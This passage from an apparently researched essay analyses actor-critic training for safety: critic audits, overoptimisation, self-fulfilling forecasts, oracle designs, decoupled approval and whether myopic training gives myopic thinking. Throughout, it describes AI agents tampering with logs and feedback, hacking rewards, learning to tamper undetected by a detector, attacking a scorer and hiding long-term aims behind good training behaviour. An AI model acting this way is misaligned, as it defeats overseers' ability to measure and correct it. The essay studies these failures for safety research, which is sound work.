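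The main obstacle is finding a reference, because the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest comparing models trained in different ways and placing more trust in large clusters that agree, though the members of a cluster can share a mistake. Estimates of the distance between rewards can also be wrong. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked their test rewards correctly, but an auditor couldn't use them as an absolute guarantee.

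### A low average error can hide a harmful policy

Suppose an auditor compares a critic's scores with trusted scores on 10,000 cases and finds an average error of 0.00045. The critic could be exactly right on 9,999 cases and, in the last one, score tampering with the logs at 4.5 instead of 0. It scores preparing a proper fix at 1.5, so an actor trained on this critic learns to tamper whenever it can.

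In general, let $D(s,a)$ be the share of test cases that use a given state and action. An average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of up to $\varepsilon / D(s,a)$ on that pair. If a bad action is worth $g$ less than the best one, the critic can still rank it first whenever

$$D(s,a) < \varepsilon / g$$

This assumes that the actor optimises fully and can take the action, and that only the test restricts the critic's errors. A harmful policy can then still get the critic's highest score, however small the average error, if the test cases rarely include the actions that policy takes.

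A test with enough coverage does limit how much the actor can lose. If every pair makes up at least a share $d$ of the test and the average error is $\varepsilon$, no single error exceeds $\varepsilon/d$. An actor that follows the critic then loses at most $2\varepsilon / (d(1-\gamma))$ of return. With 1,000 equally common pairs, an average error of 0.0001 and $\gamma = 0.9$, that limit is 2. With a million pairs, it rises to 2,000. A coding assistant that can write any command has far more than a million pairs.

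Gleave and colleagues' bound for EPIC has the same weakness. It multiplies the measured distance by $16\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ and by the size of the reward. $\kappa$ must be large enough that the optimised policies make no transition more than $\kappa$ times as often as it appears in the test distribution. If tampering is one test case in 10,000 and the trained policy always tampers at the first step, $\kappa$ is at least 10,000 and the multiplier is at least 1.6 million. Skalse and colleagues explain that this problem is hard to avoid because a test set only shows that a learned reward is accurate on that data, and optimising the reward necessarily changes the data.

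### What happens as the actor optimises the score

Overoptimisation occurs when an actor's measured score keeps rising but its true performance stalls or falls. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimised language models against them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that the gold score first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then levelled off or fell. This divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the original one.

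The same thing can happen without training, when a system generates $N$ candidate answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. A run-time critic might choose among an actor's proposals in this way. Here $K$ is conventionally $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8 for 8,192.

The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how much the amount of training data helps. Aouad and colleagues propose one for a scorer trained on $M$ comparisons:

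$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the scorer's errors. More labels raise the ceiling very slowly. If $2pM$ is 1,000, it must grow to about a trillion to double the ceiling.

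The experiments tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three sizes of smaller reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the smallest model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gains. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so this result supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula. The theory also assumes that the answers' true qualities are independent of each other, and the experiments used neither human judges nor real policy training.

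A more accurate scorer doesn't always train a better actor. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, using a larger model as the gold judge. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test stories at every size. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, by 126 Elo points on average. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about two contests in three. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy was a better trainer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

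This result is less secure than it looks. The gold judge was a verdict-only model, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the stories, it preferred those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The two training methods also differed in more than whether the judge reasoned. A high gold rating didn't guarantee varied writing either. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated model's stories began with the same line.

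The experiment also suggests that a more capable actor can run into a judge's errors sooner. With the same reasoning judge, the two smallest actors were still near their best when training ended at around 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter actor peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter actor at about step 130. Other evidence is mixed. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the 2022 study found that actor size mattered little, though it tested only two sizes. A later study of training without a separate reward model found less overoptimisation in the larger of two models.

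### From reward models to critics

Most of this evidence comes from reward models that judge one complete answer. It applies most directly to a human-labelled critic that scores one action at a time, because that critic also learns from a limited set of judgements and has to score actions unlike those in its training data. Step-level scorers for reasoning models fall between this kind of critic and one that estimates Q-values. The automatic labels in *Math-Shepherd*, like Q-values, contain a forecast and depend on the model that finishes the solution.

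An outcome-trained critic differs from a reward model frozen before training in two ways. It learns partly from its own later estimates, so an error in one state can spread to the actions that lead there. Developers also usually keep refitting it as the actor works, so if the actor exploits an overestimate and the reward turns out to be low, the next update lowers the score. But refitting corrects only bad forecasts. If tampering really produces a measured reward of 5, new data will confirm the high score.

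There is less direct evidence about critics that score single steps of a long task. Heath's critics are very simple classifiers, and he hasn't tested them against adversarial actions or changes in the environment.

According to the counterclaim, a clean audit of the critic doesn't show that the pair is safe, because training pushes the actor towards whatever scores highly, including the critic's mistakes. The average-error calculation shows that this is right for any audit that relies on a fixed set of cases. Trained attackers like Bukharin and colleagues' reduce this problem because they search for mistakes in much the same way as the actor does. But a failed attack shows only that this attacker found nothing, and a more capable actor might still succeed. Auditors would therefore have to repeat the search as the actor improves, and include the actions it has started to take.

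Myopic training can make the auditor's job easier. Under ordinary RL, the auditor has to look for scoring mistakes in every state the actor could reach. With a myopic actor and a human-labelled critic, a mistaken later score, like the 5 for the broken patch, doesn't reward the steps that lead to it. The auditor can therefore concentrate on the states the actor already visits and the first step of any route out of them. If the critic learns from outcomes, the auditor again has to check the whole route.

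## Keeping the critic from acting and out of the actor's reach

An audit tests the critic's scores with the rest of the system held fixed. In normal operation, the scores affect the actor's actions, which can in turn affect the scores. The claim that foresight is safer in the critic depends on the assumption that a part which only outputs numbers can't do much harm with foresight.

Safety researchers had a similar hope for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle so isolated that it can influence the outside world only through its answers. They point out that this may still be unsafe, because people act on the answers. If some answer changes the world in a way that earns the oracle more reward, training favours that answer. A critic is in the same position, because an actor acts on its evaluations.

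### Forecasts that make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a run-time critic forecasts the chance that a repair will succeed, and a coding assistant uses the forecast to decide how hard to try. If the forecast is 0.4 or more, the assistant works on the repair properly and succeeds 60% of the time. Below 0.4, it makes a token attempt and succeeds 5% of the time. Developers grade the critic by its squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

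| Critic's forecast | Assistant's effort | Actual chance of success | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Full | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | Full | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | Token | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.05 both come true, so both are what Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call fixed points in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The 0.05 forecast has a much smaller error because near-certain failure is easy to predict. If training favours whichever forecast ends up most accurate, it favours 0.05, and the users lose most of their repairs. Comparing forecasts with results wouldn't reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while its forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

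The forecast with the lowest expected error can be dishonest. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-flip example, a forecast $p$ makes the true chance of success $0.7 + 0.2(p - 0.5)$. Only a forecast of 0.75 matches the true chance it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 overstates the true chance, which rises to only 0.77, yet its expected squared error is 0.183. The inflated forecast makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds.

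Changing the grading formula only partly solves the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues study proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts when forecasts have no influence. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. With two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But such rules are impractical because they make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and the ordinary quadratic rule, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecasts and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

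### Fitting to results and selecting for results

All of this assumes that training accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. Ordinary fitting instead treats the recorded outcomes as given and moves the forecast towards them. If a repair critic starts by forecasting a 0.7 chance of success, the assistant makes a full effort, 60% of repairs succeed and the forecast settles at 0.6. If it starts at 0.2, the assistant makes only token attempts, which almost always fail, and the forecast settles at 0.05. The starting forecast determines which value training reaches, and the smaller error at 0.05 has no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI model trained this way could be safer, since its forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve any goal.

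Ordinary fitting can still leave the critic stuck at a bad fixed point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that repeated retraining can converge on the model with the highest error of all, once the model's effect on the data is taken into account. Researchers who want accurate predictions regard this as a failure, but error is a poor measure of whether a critic's fixed point is good, because users in the repair example would want the less accurate of the two fixed points.

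Ordinary fitting also does little to push a critic toward sacrificing accuracy now to make later questions easier, as Demski's predictor example showed. He adds in *Partial Agency* that any other part of the network that can answer the easier question gets the same credit without having sacrificed accuracy earlier, so the manipulating part tends to lose out. Demski calls the manipulation fragile but not impossible. In the comments, Wei Dai raised a different danger, that a very capable learned system might adopt the goal of making the stored error small and overwrite it directly. Another commenter found this unlikely because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer the system runs on.

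A critic fitted to a fixed set of human labels faces neither kind of pressure, since its scores can't change labels that people have already given. Labels collected while the actor works are less independent of the critic's scores, because the scores affect which situations the overseer sees and may sway her if she sees the scores too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) add in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system trained on human feedback could improve its results by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

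### Hidden incentives to shift the data

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the training method would teach that behaviour. They built small tests in which a learner could do better by changing its own future data, and checked which training methods taught it to do so.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step, so the learner loses accuracy now but gains it later. Plain supervised training almost never taught learners to do this. Population-based training often did when the population was large. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, so a learner that has made its own numbers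 easier to predict gets copied.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperation shows that training has credited an effect the designers meant to exclude, though it isn't bad in itself here. Agents learned to defect under plain myopic training, but adding population-based training again often led them to cooperate.

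Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ failed this test without any outer selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates can reflect this correlation and rate the two moves about equally. Five runs of a toy problem are limited evidence. But Q-learning acts directly on a critic's scores, so the test shows that a critic fitted to the pair's own behaviour can credit delayed effects even when its discount factor is zero.

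Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any benefit from its manipulation goes to another learner. This reduced failures to nearly normal levels in both tests, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and drove away users who disliked it. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than plain training, but the users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. These effects on users were built into the simulation, so the results don't measure how strong they are in reality.

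Developers can reproduce this kind of selection by hand. If they deploy several repair critics and keep the one with the smallest error, they will keep the critic that forecasts 0.05. Testing all the critics on the same recorded episodes, which none of them influenced, would remove that critic's advantage.

### Forecasts that nobody acts on

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design, the counterfactual oracle, applies the same idea during training. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the answer automatically for its accuracy. The rest of the time people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward. With $I_E$ equal to 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, the reward is

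$$R = I_E\, S(F,o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, $F$ the quantity in question and $o$ the oracle's answer. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) finds that the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies disappears, because the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. If they had instead kept refitting the network to the public results, its forecast for this company would have risen from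 6 to 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually to 10.5, where the profit would match the forecast.

To train a critic this way, developers would hide its scores for some whole episodes, let an engineer choose every action, and fit the critic only to those episodes. Hiding a single score wouldn't be enough, because the critic's later scores would still affect the return. With whole episodes hidden, the critic would learn what return to expect when the engineer chooses the actions. If its estimates were exact, a myopic actor using them would do at least as well as the engineer. But the developers would need many episodes of human work, and the scores wouldn't reflect what the actor and critic can achieve together. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would then learn to forecast a world influenced by the second one's answer. For the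 same reason, the engineer couldn't use another copy of the critic for guidance.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the system plans with a model where its answers go unread, although people always read them in reality. The system's forecasts would then depend on how accurately that model represents a world without those answers.

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a short list that people have judged safe. Its designers must settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question, because otherwise a series of individually harmless answers could add up to a dangerous message. A critic fits this design poorly over many steps. Choosing among 32 proposed actions conveys only 5 bits, but 200 such choices convey 1,000 bits, and an outcome-trained critic's first score gets its final grade only after all the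 later scores have affected the return. The repair forecast is also the kind of question that Armstrong and O'Rourke consider worst for this oracle, one where giving an answer can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one.

### Asking about one action and carrying out another

The actor can also influence the critic, or whoever supplies the critic's labels. Myopic training removes the reward for preparing such influence in advance, but an action can still raise its own score. Suppose a coding assistant can fix a bug, which its overseer rates at 1, or tamper with the rating system, which she rates at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next recorded rating. If she rates each action after the assistant carries it out, the system records 1 for fixing and 10 for tampering, and a myopic actor learns to tamper.

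Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by drawing two actions from the policy independently. The agent carries out the first, $a$, and asks the overseer about the second, $k$. Training then adjusts only the probability of the action she rated:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s), \qquad \tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

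Here $\delta(s,k)$ is her true approval of $k$, and $c_{s'}$ is the distortion in the state that $a$ produced. If the assistant tampers half the time, half of all ratings gain 10 points, whichever action she was rating. The average recorded rating is 6 for fixing and 5 for tampering, so fixing still leads by 1.

The proof relies on the independence of $a$ and $k$. The expected update splits into two terms:

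$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{s'}\right]\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\right]$$

The last factor is zero, because probabilities must add up to 1, so the pushes on different actions cancel out on average. The average update is therefore the same as if nobody could tamper. The overseer doesn't have to recognise tampering, as long as her ratings don't favour it.

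Independence at each step isn't always enough. In a two-action problem, Uesato and colleagues found that a Q-learning version could still learn to tamper. Whenever the policy leaned towards tampering, the agent both tampered more and requested more ratings of tampering, so inflated ratings coincided with requests to rate tampering. The same kind of correlation misled Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner. Giving more weight to ratings of actions that the agent seldom asks to have rated corrects for this. With the correction, the agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without it and none with ordinary approval.

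They also tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Movable blocks store the feedback, and an agent can change its recorded score by pushing them.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic, approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
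| Myopic, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic training. Myopically trained agents didn't go looking for the blocks, but they did tamper when they came across one on the way to an apple. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes, which suggests that audits can fail when agents are trained against them.

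The experiment used two training runs per method, and its approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it doesn't test human judgement. The proof assumes that every rating shifts by the same amount, whichever action is being rated. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises its own rating more than others, for example by convincing the overseer that tampering is useful. Decoupling also requires the overseer to judge actions whose results she will never see. This suits a critic trained on human labels, but one trained on outcomes can't learn from an action that nobody carried out.

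Decoupling changes what training rewards, but it doesn't stop an actor from reaching the scoring system. The AI evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how an evaluation's scorer worked. Developers can separate the actor from the critic in their design, and even prove that training gives the actor no reason to interfere, yet still run both on machines the actor can get into.

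### A critic whose every score the actor obeys

If the actor always takes the action with the highest score, the critic has as much influence over what happens as if it acted itself, except that a run-time critic can choose only among the actions the actor proposes. A sceptic could therefore object that the distinction between actor and critic is empty, and would be right as far as influence is concerned.

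A critic that has influence may or may not be trained to use it. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as RL. For a critic, the forecasts would be the actions and their accuracy would be the reward. Developers set up that RL problem when they select critics for accuracy on data that the critics influenced, even if they think of the critic as a passive predictor. If they instead fit the critic to fixed labels, or to episodes that its scores didn't affect, the two-agent diagram, in which the critic gains only from accuracy, reflects a real difference between the critic and an actor.

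That difference does not protect against a faulty reward. An outcome-trained critic that scores log tampering at 4.5 is only forecasting the reward, but an actor that follows its scores will tamper with the log. Similarly, hacking returned in the loan task when approval came from playing the task out.

Developers could also have the actor sometimes ignore the critic. Oesterheld and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that people who act on forecasts should sometimes choose at random, to keep the forecasters honest. Suppose the assistant gives full effort to a random tenth of repairs, whatever the critic forecasts. If the critic gives each repair a single score, that score would rise only from 0.05 to about 0.1, and the assistant would go on neglecting the other repairs. A critic that scores full and token effort separately would learn from those trials that full effort succeeds 60% of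 the time.

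## What the actor absorbs from the critic

With enough training on a critic's scores, the actor can learn to predict them. Because the scores depend on what happens later, predicting them well may require predicting those later events. The actor would then have foresight of its own, which developers couldn't remove by auditing or replacing the critic.

### Short-sighted training and long-range thinking

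In 2020 Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether myopic training was worth its drawbacks, but they agreed that it needn't produce a system that thinks myopically. Ngo's argument starts with an overseer whose approval equals the optimal Q-values. If an ordinary RL agent does better by planning a route to high-reward states, a myopically trained agent benefits from the same planning, because it has to know where an action leads to tell whether the action's Q-value is high.

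For example, suppose the coding assistant has learnt from thousands of reports that reproducing a bug scores well. It could do this from habit, with no idea of the later fix. Then it gets a report of a bug that wipes the customer's database every time it occurs. A far-sighted critic gives reproducing this bug a low score, so an assistant that considers what would happen scores better than one that acts from habit. Training credits only the present action, but it also strengthens whatever thinking led to it. The more varied the tasks, the more often looking ahead will improve the present score.

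Shah went a little further than Ngo. He thought myopic training wasn't particularly likely to produce myopic thinking in a generally intelligent system, and he didn't count such thinking as a major benefit of the method.

Hubinger cared more about myopic thinking than about myopic training. He hoped for a model that only tries to answer as its overseer would, even if the overseer plans far ahead. Demski objected that a system that learns Q-values is not significantly different from one that myopically imitates it. Hubinger replied that the two could differ internally. An imitator would copy the overseer's odd habits, while a system pursuing the overseer's goal directly would drop them and might also give simpler answers now to make its later work easier. Another participant asked what in myopic training would favour the imitator over the system that had adopted the overseer's goal. Nobody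 gave a convincing answer. Shah reported that he, Ngo and Demski saw value in myopic thinking but didn't expect myopic training to produce it.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

This argument is informal, but part of it has a mathematical counterpart. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learnt about its environment to be good at many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

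Their agent receives a goal along with the history so far, and picks an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, it must succeed with at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best achievable probability:

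$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions. Write $p$ for the true probability of any one transition. Under these conditions, their Theorem 1 shows that for any $n$ above 1, the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat p$ with

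$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an auditor offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose restarting a crashed server works 70% of the time, and the auditor wants to learn this figure without asking the agent for it. The auditor sets a task of 100 restarts, with the server crashing again before each one, and offers two ways to succeed. The agent can open file A first and then have at most $k$ restarts work, or open file B first and then have more than $k$ work. A competent agent opens B when $k = 20$, because more than 20 successes are almost certain, and opens A when $k = 90$. The auditor raises $k$ one step at a time, and a perfect agent switches files at 70, the median number of successes, which the auditor divides by 100 to get 0.7.

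An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Each restart adds two subgoals, which gives the task a depth of 201. At that depth, the bound allows an error of 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one that is half as likely to succeed as it could be. Quadrupling the number of restarts halves both limits. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have absorbed an accurate model if it keeps its success rate on very deep goals.

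Rare events are an exception. If a restart corrupted the disk once in 1,000 times, the bound at this depth would be 0.003, three times the probability of corruption. The agent could be competent by this standard without having learnt that a restart can corrupt the disk.

### When the agent only has to succeed at once

Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy is consistent with any single transition probability having any value from 0 to 1.

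Suppose the auditor can only ask the agent to get the server working on the next step, and the agent restarts it instead of reloading its settings. This shows that a restart is at least as likely to work, but both chances could be 1% or 99%. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for any immediate goal, so the agent's choices are consistent with every possible probability of success. An agent of this kind needs to know only which action is best, not how often it works.

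Richens and colleagues tested recovery in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and applied a simplified version of the procedure. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth queried | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
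|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions helped much more when the agent had more experience, but stopped helping once they had revealed what it had learned. Every agent failed some goals completely, which makes the bound in Theorem 1 uninformative, but the procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model.

The experiment is weaker evidence about actors, though, because its agents learnt an explicit world model and planned with it. The procedure used only their choices, so the test shows that behaviour can reveal a model that already exists. Here, only the theorem supports the claim that an actor without an explicit model would form one.

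### Which theorem covers a trained actor

Training an actor with $\gamma = 0$ doesn't bring it under Theorem 2. Richens and colleagues classify agents by what they can achieve, and both theorems hold however the agent was trained. Their myopic agent is guaranteed to be good only at goals it can reach in one step, but an actor trained on far-sighted scores is supposed to do long tasks well, and with an exact critic it does them as well as possible.

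Theorem 1 may not cover it either, because that theorem requires competence at many goals. Suppose an actor is trained only to handle bug reports, and a proper fix works with probability $p$ after the assistant reproduces the bug, and otherwise earns nothing. Preparing is then worth $2.7p$, against 1 for a quick patch. If the actor prepares and its choice is optimal, an observer can conclude that $p$ is at least 0.37. The optimal policy is the same whether $p$ is 0.4 or 0.99, so the actor could have learnt to prepare without learning much else.

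A general assistant is much closer to the agent in Theorem 1. Users give it goals in words, and many take several steps. If its success rate on enough deep goals meets the bound, its policy must contain a world model, even if the training rule was myopic and every score came from a human overseer. The proof needs only a set of either-or tasks like the restarts, not every possible goal.

Where the world model is located depends on whether the critic works at run time or during training. With a run-time critic, the actor and critic produce the competent policy together. In the extreme case, the actor proposes random actions and the critic picks the best, so the actor contains no world model. With a training-time critic, developers release the actor alone. If the released actor still meets the conditions, the information must be in the actor, because no other component is left. A general agent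 that works without its critic therefore can't keep foresight in a separate component, at least in the sense of knowing what actions lead to.

Several steps between this result and a dangerous actor remain unproved. Richens and colleagues don't know what an agent must learn when it sees only part of its environment, as a coding assistant does. They also stress that the theorem shows that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in a gigantic table would satisfy the theorem without planning. No real actor could store such a table, so planning more plausibly explains competence at unfamiliar tasks, but this doesn't prove that the actor plans. The procedure also takes the agent's goals as given, so it recovers what the agent has learnt about the world but not which outcomes the agent would pursue if nobody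 set it a goal.

Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could also use the result for safety, by extracting the model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would improve as the agent did. However, their procedure estimates one transition at a time, which is infeasible for an assistant that can write any command. They leave a scalable version to future work.

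### Language models and missing critics

A language model may have this knowledge before any critic scores it. Developers first pretrain it to predict huge amounts of text, which includes plans, explanations of why plans failed, and programs with their bug reports. RL starts from a model that can already describe how a change to the logs would affect a later test. The model in the MONA coding task, for instance, was already good at programming before RL began. So even if the actor absorbed nothing from the critic, it would still have some foresight.

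Many language models also have no learned critic to separate. A widely used method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1, replaces the critic with a comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a score based on its reward $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

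Suppose the coding assistant makes four attempts at a bug report. Two are quick patches that earn 1 each, one is a proper fix that earns 3, and one tampers with the logs and earns 5. The average is 2.5, and the scores are −0.90 for each patch, 0.30 for the fix and 1.51 for tampering. In the basic method, every token of an attempt gets that attempt's score, so in the tampering attempt, training reinforces the change to the logs as strongly as the broken patch that followed. This is ordinary RL, in which nobody has to forecast anything and the actor learns whatever foresight the task requires.

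Dropping the critic saves memory, since the critic in earlier methods was often about as large as the actor. It also loses detail about which steps helped, because a long attempt can contain both good and bad ones. VAPO, a method that researchers at ByteDance published in 2025, brought back a learned critic that estimates partway through an answer how well the answer will turn out. The researchers reported better results on competition mathematics than critic-free methods had achieved with a model of the same size. This critic learns from outcomes, so it would also learn to rate tampering highly if the tampering worked. Researchers continue to publish methods of both types, but the largest American companies disclose little about how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how often these companies use learned critics.

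Developers normally release the actor without a critic, whether they trained it with GRPO or VAPO. With either method, an auditor can examine the reward, the recorded attempts and the actor, and with VAPO the auditor can also query a saved copy of the critic if the developers kept one. That copy shows what training encouraged at the time, which may differ from what the actor learnt. Replacing the critic would mean training the actor again, which might change how the actor behaves without removing its knowledge of how to behave otherwise.

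MONA doesn't need a learned critic either. In the coding and loan experiments, another language model judged the first step directly. Developers could combine this with GRPO by sampling several options for the current step, having the overseer rate them and comparing the ratings within the group. Auditors could still question the overseer that makes the forecasts, but the released system would again contain only the actor.

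The actor's reasoning is then the most informative thing left to check. Ngo counted an agent's thoughts during a step as part of its action, so an overseer could score them too. He gave the example of an agent that changes its plan when its supervisor starts paying more attention. The change suggests that the first plan was manipulative. An ordinary RL agent could be penalised at that point, and training would also discourage the earlier plan. A strictly myopic learner has already been scored on that plan, so the overseer would have had to recognise the manipulation when scoring it.

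### Knowing a hack and choosing it

Defenders of myopic training can accept all of this, because their case depends on what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a MONA agent may know how to carry out a hack that nobody would detect, but they argue that it won't choose to, because it gains nothing now from a reward at a later step. An opaque strategy earns no extra approval, and carrying it out probably takes effort that could have gone into steps the overseer values. They conclude that the agent will probably learn to affect the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer, even if it can reason about other ways.

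The MONA coding experiment gives this some support. Agents trained with MONA and agents trained with ordinary RL both tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary RL taught them to continue. However, the task was small and the hack was already known, and what an agent tries by chance in training is limited evidence of what it would do with a plan of its own.

The reply is strongest for an actor that gets its motives from the scores. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that RL creates for multi-step hacking and doesn't guarantee anything about the policy, so an actor might still hack for some other reason.

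Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* explains why such a reason could survive training. In this model, training favours any pattern of thought that produces behaviour that gets it reinforced, so it can favour very different motives. One coding assistant might want approval, another might care about working software, and a third might behave well because it expects trust to help it reach some distant aim. If all three take the same actions in training, they get the same scores, whether the scores are myopic or not. MONA would penalise the third assistant for spending a step on preparations that looked useless to the overseer, but not for waiting until after release to make them.

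The disagreement is about where a long-term aim would come from. If ordinary RL is the main source, because it rewards plans with delayed benefits, then myopic training removes most of the danger. But if pretraining or chance could produce such an aim, an actor that can already plan would be able to pursue it, and a well-designed critic would not reveal this.

### The exchange over behaviourist rewards

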